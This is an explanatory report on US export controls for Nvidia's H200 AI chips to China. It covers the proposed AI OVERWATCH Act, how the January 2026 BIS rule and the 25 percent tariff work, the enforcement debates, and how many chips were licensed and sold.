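# The AI OVERWATCH Act and the sale of Nvidia H200 chips to China

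## AI chips, export licenses and the change of policy on China

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would require the Commerce Department to notify lawmakers before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China, and would ban sales of the most powerful ones. Its sponsors introduced it in December 2025, the same month President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers. As of December 6, 2026, the bill is not law, but congressional leaders plan to attach a version of it to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that they got the last approval they needed, from Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, on December 3.

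### What a data-center AI chip does

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, distinguishes two uses for these chips, training and inference. To train an AI model, the chips repeatedly run vast datasets through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. In inference, they run the finished model to produce answers for users. Both uses consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so how fast a chip can multiply and add limits how fast it can do either.

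A model's parameters are stored in memory chips beside the processor and must move to the processor before it can compute with them. The rate at which they move, called memory bandwidth, also limits how fast a chip can run a model. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H200 has to read all of it to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, which takes about 15 milliseconds at the chip's bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

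Operators reduce the waste by answering many users in one batch, so that the chips read the parameters once for the whole batch. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits the size of the batch. Training is less affected, because the chips process long stretches of text together and do far more arithmetic each time they read the parameters.

The H200 has the same computing power as its predecessor, the H100, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of how much memory matters. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, both contain one GH100 processor die (a single piece of silicon), but the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced type. Nvidia lists 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the H100, and 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. Nvidia reports that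 the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, and the larger GPT-3 1.6 times as fast.

Those numbers are preliminary and come from the seller, and in the Llama test the H200 handled 32 requests at a time while the H100 handled eight. The gain therefore reflects the H200's larger memory as well as its higher bandwidth, which is only 1.4 times the H100's. None of the gain came from extra computing power, so a rule based only on computing power would treat the two chips as equals.

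### Export licenses and who grants them

An export license is government permission for a particular export. A company must obtain one before it ships a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Trump signed in August 2018 as part of that year's defense bill.

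The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes the bureau's powers under ECRA. The bureau may keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and prohibit unlicensed exports. These powers also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. ECRA also lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. BIS did so in January 2026, and its new policy on the H200 took effect on the day it was published.

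Congress wrote ECRA but has a small role in administering it. The act requires a yearly report to Congress on how BIS has carried it out. It also requires BIS to keep much licensing information confidential, with limited exceptions when the responsible committees request it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). These provisions don't let lawmakers review a chip license before BIS grants it.

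For each class of item, BIS publishes the standard by which it will judge applications, and the quarrel over the H200 began with a change from one standard to another:

- Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS starts from refusal, and the applicant has to show why its export deserves an exception.
- Under *case-by-case review*, BIS and the other agencies that examine applications start from no set answer. They decide on the facts of the particular sale.

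Under either policy, the company needs a license and BIS can refuse it, but the choice of policy affects who applies. BIS estimated that its January 2026 change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

### How the rules measure a chip

New chips appear too often for BIS to control them by name, so it sets thresholds of performance. Since October 2023 it has relied on two measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

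TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts results for different bit lengths on one scale. A chip that supports several bit lengths is rated by its highest TPP, with the TPPs of all its processing units added together.

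The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised type used in current advanced chips, but not memory stacks. Density matters because a company could get around a limit on TPP alone by dividing a powerful design into several small chips, each under the limit, and selling them for use together. Those chips would still have a high density.

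For the H200, the calculation starts from Nvidia's specification of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the dense rate, without the shortcut, which is half as high: 1,979 trillion. Then

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the 16-bit setting leads to the same result, because it runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. For the die, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* gives an area of 814 square millimeters, and a table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* has the same figure for the H200 itself. So

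Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

These figures are for the H200 SXM, the standard version for large servers. Nvidia also sells a lower-power version, the H200 NVL, whose TPP is about 13,400 by the same method.

The H200's TPP is calculated from its dense speed, which is half the advertised sparse speed. The halving is easy to overlook, and without it the H200 would have a TPP of about 31,700, well over the limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. The dense figure puts it well under the limit. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, exceeds the limit. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes a TPP of 36,000, more than twice the H200's. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, nonetheless considers memory bandwidth arguably the most important improvement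 from one generation to the next.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. It argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also argued that China sought the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

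A year later it rewrote the thresholds. Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the first version. BIS rejected the complaint but simplified the calculation anyway, and it also widened the net. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, an engineer's comparison of chips, noted that the new thresholds covered most high-performance GPUs, among them the A800, which Nvidia had made for Chinese customers after the first round of controls. A data-center chip fell under the 2023 rule if it met any row of this table:

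| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips for other purposes, such as video games, were not controlled unless their TPP reached 4,800. Data-center chips in the lower tier could qualify for an exception based on notice to BIS. BIS presumed it would deny licenses for upper-tier chips if the buyer was in China or Macau, or had its headquarters or parent company there. It presumed approval for most other destinations that needed a license.

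The H200 lies far inside the upper tier, at more than three times both the TPP of 4,800 and the density of 5.92. (The Institute for Progress puts the H200 and H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which is right if one measures from 1,600, the lowest TPP in the table.)

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a reduced chip of the same Hopper generation, designed to fall just outside the table. According to specifications that Chiao passed on when they were still a rumor, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 in the third row. Its die is 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 in the fourth row.

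However, the table has no column for memory, so Nvidia did not have to limit it. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, more than the H100. Chiao immediately saw that the rule left room for chips with little computing power and high transfer rates. Such chips are poorly suited to training large models, but low computing power is much less of a drawback for inference, where the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

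### From the H20 to the H200

When Trump began his second term in January 2025, Nvidia was still selling the H20 in China, and there was a debate about whether to stop the sales. In April his administration announced it would ban them. By July, Khawam recounts, it had changed its mind and said it would allow them, though the H20 still required a license.

The Chinese government then told domestic companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Khawam doubts that security was the main reason and thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press Washington for a better chip. Trump denied China at least one Blackwell chip, the B30A, in trade negotiations. But in December 2025, whether or not because of Chinese pressure, he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which was better than the earlier chip. The policy also covered the MI325X, a comparable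 chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

The Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. By total processing performance (TPP) alone, the ratio is about 6.7. Within eight months, the administration went from banning the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, to permitting the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832. The Institute for Progress called such sales a substantial departure from the administration's own strategy, which until then had been to deny powerful AI hardware to rivals.

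The government was to receive 25 percent, which it takes as a tariff on imports. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the new license policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes the chips in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for shipments that leave from the United States. Chips bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, and the tariff is due when they do. Critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal.

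Officials gave several reasons for the new policy. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers." Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if a shortage drives China to build its own.

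Sacks's argument rests on a prediction about Chinese industry that conflicts with the policy of 2022 and 2023, and people who share the same goal can disagree about it. Khawam points to a different break with the past, since earlier administrations insisted that national security export controls were not negotiable. The government banned one chip in April, allowed it in July, and in December allowed a much stronger one in return for a quarter of the sale price, which makes the chips look like a matter of trade policy.

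### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress had already tried in 2025 to limit the administration's discretion over chip exports. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Unlike the BIS controls, it set no limit on the performance of exported chips. The bill would have left few chips for China when American buyers wanted all that Nvidia could supply, but it would have restricted exports very little in a glut.

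The Senate passed the measure, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. At a hearing a year later, on December 3, 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana complained to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill.

The January 2026 rule kept part of the GAIN AI Act's idea by requiring exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States. But BIS wrote that condition and can remove it, again without notice, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

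Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) likened it to Congress's existing oversight of arms sales. Mast's draft required the administration to tell Congress about AI chip sales to adversaries if the chips were at least as capable as the H20. It did not rank customers.

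## What the January 2026 rule allows

The H200 rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It made certain chips eligible for case-by-case review if the exporter gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a series of certifications and supporting data, but it did not approve any sale.

To be eligible, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security names two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is only just below the TPP limit, at between 20,800 and 21,000, judging from the tariff that Trump imposed on the same two chips. Weaker chips such as the H100 also qualify. The bandwidth limit fills a gap in the 2023 thresholds, which did not cover memory.

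According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The operative text does not include this requirement, but a cap on export volume has a similar effect because a chip with no U.S. sales has an export allowance of zero.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China (including Hong Kong) or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips would ship from a third country, if a Chinese buyer wants to pass them on to another company in China, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data center abroad. McGuire says in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the limit on foreign data centers keeps Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers worldwide, but also means that every chip goes to China itself, where it can serve AI training and other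 sensitive uses.

### Following one shipment

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. Nvidia applies through BIS's online system. It states the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power consumption and speed of connection to other chips, and explains any change in these numbers since launch. It also reports how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia neither includes the certifications nor commits to submit them before export, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

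Nvidia must then certify that the sale will not delay any American order, new or existing, for any of its advanced chips, including Blackwell. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not use capacity at foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) that would otherwise serve American users. Neither certification covers customers in allied countries.

The rule also caps the volume of H200 exports to China at half of what Nvidia has shipped for use in the United States.

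Nvidia also confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no party to the sale is on certain government blacklists. These confirmations rely on BIS's own definitions and lists. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies," so a company on that list can still be eligible to buy.

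Several conditions cover a cloud company's customers, who can use the chips without possessing them. The buyer has to describe its "know your customer" procedures, the checks it uses to identify customers and turn away forbidden ones. Nvidia passes the description to BIS. The rule's preamble refers to "rigorous" procedures, but the regulation requires only a description.

Nvidia must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. It must verify that the cloud company will not give the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips to anyone the license does not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Military users are not allowed remote access to those models. Taken literally, the condition on weights would stop the cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Chinese AI companies often do.

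Finally, Nvidia describes the physical security at the buyer's site and arranges for an independent laboratory to test every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. Nvidia sends the result to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the chips leave. A BIS press release says the testing will verify "performance and security," but the rule requires the laboratory to check only technical capabilities.

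| Condition | Who attests | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| American supply | Exporter | BIS, from the exporter's data | Refusal; penalties if the exporter lied |
| Volume cap | Exporter | BIS, from the exporter's sales figures | Same |
| No military use | Exporter | BIS and other reviewing agencies | Refusal before the sale; penalties after it |
| Customer checks | Buyer, through the exporter | Buyer screens its users; BIS sees the description | The rule names none |
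| Remote users and model weights | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS | The rule names none |
| Physical security | Exporter | BIS, from the description | The rule names none |
| Chip performance | Laboratory | Laboratory, on a sample | No export; BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time |

BIS writes that it "will routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It does not describe the methods.

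Where the rule specifies no consequence, the general penalties of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) apply. A false statement to BIS can bring a civil fine of $300,000 (more after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the loss of export privileges. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual. These penalties are easiest to impose on the American exporter, but most of the conduct the rule tries to control would be the Chinese buyer's.

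### How many chips the cap allows

The regulation states the cap in computing power:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped for use in the United States

Both sides of the comparison are running totals for one model of chip. The American total runs from the chip's first sale in the United States to the date of the application. Nvidia's allowance for the H200 therefore depends on all its American sales of the chip since 2024, and a slow year does not reduce it.

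The most widely used estimate of the allowance comes from Janet Egan and James Sanders, in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.) They work it out as follows:

- Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation by the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The H200 went into commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024, so Egan and Sanders attribute about 2 million of these to it.
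- About 85 percent went to the United States. They get this from another Epoch estimate, which puts 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 11.5 percent in other countries outside China.
- Half of 85 percent of 2 million is 850,000 H200s.
- AMD's sales of the MI325X equal about 97,000 H200s in computing power. The same calculation adds about 41,000.

The total is about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what they expect Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

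The inputs to this estimate are rough. The 85 percent is a share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, which may not match H200 sales. Every ten percentage points of error in that figure would change the allowance by 100,000 chips. Nvidia's count of H200s sold in the United States would remove most of the uncertainty, but the rule requires the company only to report that count to BIS, not to publish it.

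McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates a cap of about 1 million H200s because he treats the 2 million as American sales alone. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the CNAS figure but projects that the allowance will grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first. Egan and Sanders expect little growth because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

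These numbers would be higher if BIS also licensed the H100 and the other chips under the ceilings. CNAS estimates that the total would then be 2.3 million H200-equivalents, but it assumes that the government will approve only the two chips on which it collects 25 percent.

The first license figures are close to the estimate. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But at least 225,000 were AMD's, and by the CNAS figures the cap would allow only about 31,000 MI325X chips. Perhaps AMD sold far more in the United States than Epoch estimated, or the licenses included other AMD models. Otherwise, BIS approved more chips than AMD could export under the cap.

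### The 25 percent payment

The H200 rule contains no fee. Trump imposed the charge separately on January 14, 2026, in a proclamation whose text is in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It puts a 25 percent tariff on imported chips that fall within either of two narrow bands:

| Chip in the band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
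|---|---|---|
| H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

The H100 is not covered because its memory is too slow. The lower-power H200 NVL also seems not to be covered, because its TPP of about 13,400 is below the first band.

The H200 rule requires chips going from Taiwan to China to be tested in the United States, and the tariff is due when they enter the country. Importers can often get a refund of the duty on goods they re-export, known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. With drawback, Nvidia might have recovered most of the money as soon as the chips left.

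The proclamation also exempts nearly every domestic use, including data centers, research, startups, consumer products, industry and government. The Commerce Secretary can add more exemptions. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies sales of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. The $6.75 billion would be about 0.13 percent of a year's federal tax revenue.

The simplest of several legal objections to this arrangement rests on ECRA, which says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the tariff is such a fee and that the government has only moved its collection from the licensing office to customs. Defenders can answer that the tariff rests on a different statute and that a chip made in the United States could go to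 China without incurring the tariff. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees and considers the outcome hard to predict.

The tariff was imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted tariffs under Section 232. In February 2026, when it struck down Trump's tariffs under an emergency-powers law, the Court contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorize duties. But this tariff's purpose is harder to justify. Commerce had found that the United States depends too much on foreign chips, and a tariff on chips that stay only long enough for a test does little to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests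 that the arrangement could be described as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs."

The 25 percent charge also raises a constitutional problem, because the Export Clause forbids taxes and duties on exports. The Supreme Court allows general taxes that happen to fall on exported goods, but not taxes imposed on goods because they are being exported. It has struck down taxes on export shipping documents and on insurance for export voyages. It does allow user fees that match the cost of a government service, but a charge based on a chip's value does not look like one. Dong argues that the charge is an export tax in substance. However, customs collects it on imports, and at least on paper it can apply to chips that stay in the country.

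All of these objections therefore depend partly on how many chips imported for domestic use actually incur the tariff. Dong writes that the proclamation exempts virtually all of them. But the proclamation's definition of a "U.S. data center" covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI, so an established company that imports H200s for a smaller data center might owe the tariff unless another exemption applies. If many such companies paid it, the government would have a much better case that this is an ordinary import tariff.

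Trump wrote in the proclamation that the tariff would reduce reliance on foreign chips and encourage domestic manufacturing, and that the exempted imports help to build the American supply chain. These reasons explain the exemptions better than they explain a charge on chips bound for China. Trump has also described the purpose more plainly, saying that the United States would get 25 percent of the chips' dollar value.

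Courts may never decide whether the tariff is legal. Nvidia and AMD pay it but have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licenses. Dong thinks many others could sue, including competing chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers whose orders arrive late, and states that lose tax revenue. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that anyone has standing, the legal right to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the fee ban applies, but they asked only for company records. Congress could remove the ECRA objection by amending that law, but it could not authorize an export tax, because the constitutional ban also applies to Congress.

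### Whether BIS can enforce the conditions

BIS can verify some conditions while the chips are in the United States. A laboratory can measure how fast the chips run, and Nvidia's sales records show how many H200s it has shipped to American customers. The criticism concerns the other conditions, and CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable."

Whether a sale meets the supply condition depends on what would have happened without it. The H200 uses the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging at TSMC as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive has said that its advanced capacity is "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market, has sold all it can make through 2026. With these shortages, a chip made for China almost certainly displaces something else. McGuire concludes that applying the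 rule faithfully would probably block most or all exports, while applying it loosely would protect nothing. BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of chips, which suggests that it did not read the rule strictly.

The exporter's certification is also hard to verify. IAPS points out that BIS cannot see the foundries' order books and that the foundries have no reason to volunteer them. A customer whose order is late could complain, but would have to connect the delay to a Chinese sale. The possible fine of twice the sale's value, or $3 billion for 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, could deter exporters. But BIS would have to show that the certification was false, and McGuire thinks it would be difficult or impossible to prove that an exporter knew this.

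Once the chips are in China, BIS relies mostly on the buyer. Egan and Sanders give two reasons to doubt that this will work. First, Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so a cloud company is unlikely to report a customer if the Communist Party objects. Second, front companies have obtained chips before. Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. Ordinary companies also work for the Chinese military. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that almost three-quarters of the entities that won multiple AI contracts from the military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

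IAPS considers the requirements sound but sees limits to what BIS could do about a violation. The H200 has no remote off switch. BIS could refuse to license further sales, but a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips might not need more.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the arrangement at a hearing on February 10, 2026. He said that the license terms, which Commerce had worked out with the State Department, "are very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). Nvidia had not yet agreed to the proposed conditions, including the one on customer checks, so Lutnick was also telling the company not to expect easier terms. When lawmakers asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions, he deferred to Trump.

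Detailed terms are useful only if someone can check whether the buyer follows them, and Lutnick did not explain how. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, later said that Chinese buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase, but he did not say whether any had taken place. The published rule contains no such requirement, so individual licenses may be stricter than the rule. An inspector could count the chips in a building but would find it much harder to learn who had been using them over the internet. Technology that reports a chip's location, which Egan and Sanders suggest, would have the same limitation.

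The critics wrote in the first weeks of the policy and based their case on how the rule works, not on violations that anyone had caught. Enforcement also depends on how hard BIS tries. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga said he appreciated the rule but called such rules "only as good as your willingness to enforce them," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

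At the same hearing as Huizenga, Mast, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, answered Democratic critics by citing the rule's bar on military users. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the licensing records Mast released in November show approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list. Those approvals do not prove a breach, since the rule uses different definitions, but they show that the bar is narrower than it sounds.

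### Changes since January

BIS has changed related rules but apparently not the H200 policy. On November 19, 2026, it put into effect an interim final rule, a rule that applies immediately while the public can still comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not include the terms for case-by-case review of the H200 in its list of the rule's main changes.

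The November rule mostly concerns chips outside China. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is the power of about 760 H200s. Data centers that already provided that much have 90 days to get a license. BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips would end up elsewhere.

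Chinese companies now face tighter limits on renting American chips abroad, but they can still buy H200s for use in China if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. BIS issued the November rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

BIS also would not need to amend the January rule to approve stronger chips. It presumes denial for chips above the two ceilings, but it could still license a Blackwell chip for China if it decided that the case was good enough.

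## What happened to H200 sales after the rule

By May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had licensed as many as 654,000 Nvidia chips for China. Chinese customers had bought roughly 100,000 by late October. Most of the difference was due to the Chinese government, which let in small batches from the summer onward and held back the rest. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

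### Licenses and buyers

The 654,000 figure is the 879,000 approvals in the licensing records minus AMD's share of at least 225,000. It is an upper limit, and it may include some Nvidia chips other than the H200.

About ten Chinese companies had licenses by May, including Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The United States cleared each to buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten full allowances would total a million chips, more than BIS had approved by May, so either some buyers got smaller allowances or BIS approved more later. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that licenses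 were reaching a broader group of buyers.

BIS does not publish the licenses, so the public knows their terms mainly from what officials have told Congress. Nvidia had not yet accepted the terms in February, and Khawam wrote in March that strict American terms had delayed shipments. The US government therefore slowed the sales for some months after deciding to allow them, but the Chinese government was holding up orders at the same time, and it is hard to say which delay mattered more.

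### How Beijing limited purchases

China had lobbied hard for better American chips during the Biden administration. When Trump offered the H200 in December 2025, the Chinese government called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam. Early in 2026 it gave some of them conditional approval to buy, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well.

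The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also had to approve each purchase. Chinese companies thus needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and for months the Chinese government gave almost none. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training AI models. The Information reported this and put the likely total at fewer than 200,000 chips, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. For inference, the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. That policy would let developers train on a chip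 that Chinese manufacturers cannot yet match, while those manufacturers would keep much of the inference business.

The first sizable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of the maximum the United States allowed them to buy. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could ship those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

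Hong Kong is one of the few places that satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. The January rule covers sales to users there, and Beijing does not treat chips in Hong Kong as having entered the mainland. But Tom's Hardware says Hong Kong cannot supply electricity on the scale required. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

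H200s had piled up in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Chinese companies evidently wanted the H200, but their government was reluctant. Nvidia has said that its licenses for the chip have not generated much interest. Yet by the end of October, one person told Reuters, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

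Analysts disagreed early on about China's motives. Khawam quotes McGuire as calling the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," since Chinese companies were so short of computing power. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis thought China was trying to build up its own chip industry while getting the best available chip in the meantime. The policy that officials described in July is close to Kourabi's account. McGuire may still be right that Beijing hoped for a better offer, but it has held out for almost a year even though this has hurt its own companies.

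### How many H200s Nvidia sold

Nvidia has disclosed its revenue from these sales but not the number of chips, which has to be estimated. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) cites Nvidia's report that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia (2026) reported total data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter, which ended July 26, so the Chinese sales came to less than $890 million.

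Sales rose in the following quarter, which ended on October 25. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at that time its interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China. That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

At $30,000 a chip, the price implied by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's tariff estimate, these revenues correspond to fewer than 30,000 H200s in the second quarter and about 80,000 in the third. These counts are rough, because a price of $25,000 would raise the two-quarter total to as much as 130,000, and "Hopper data center products" may include equipment other than H200s, which would lower it. But they are consistent with the reports of about 10,000 chips for each of several companies.

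| Measure | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American export cap | 850,000 | CNAS estimate for the H200 |
| BIS approvals through May | At most about 654,000 | Licensing records, all Nvidia chips |
| Stock in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | Two people who spoke to Reuters |
| Expected Chinese approvals as of July | Fewer than 200,000 | Report in The Information |
| Sales through October 25 | Roughly 100,000 | Nvidia's revenue at $30,000 a chip |

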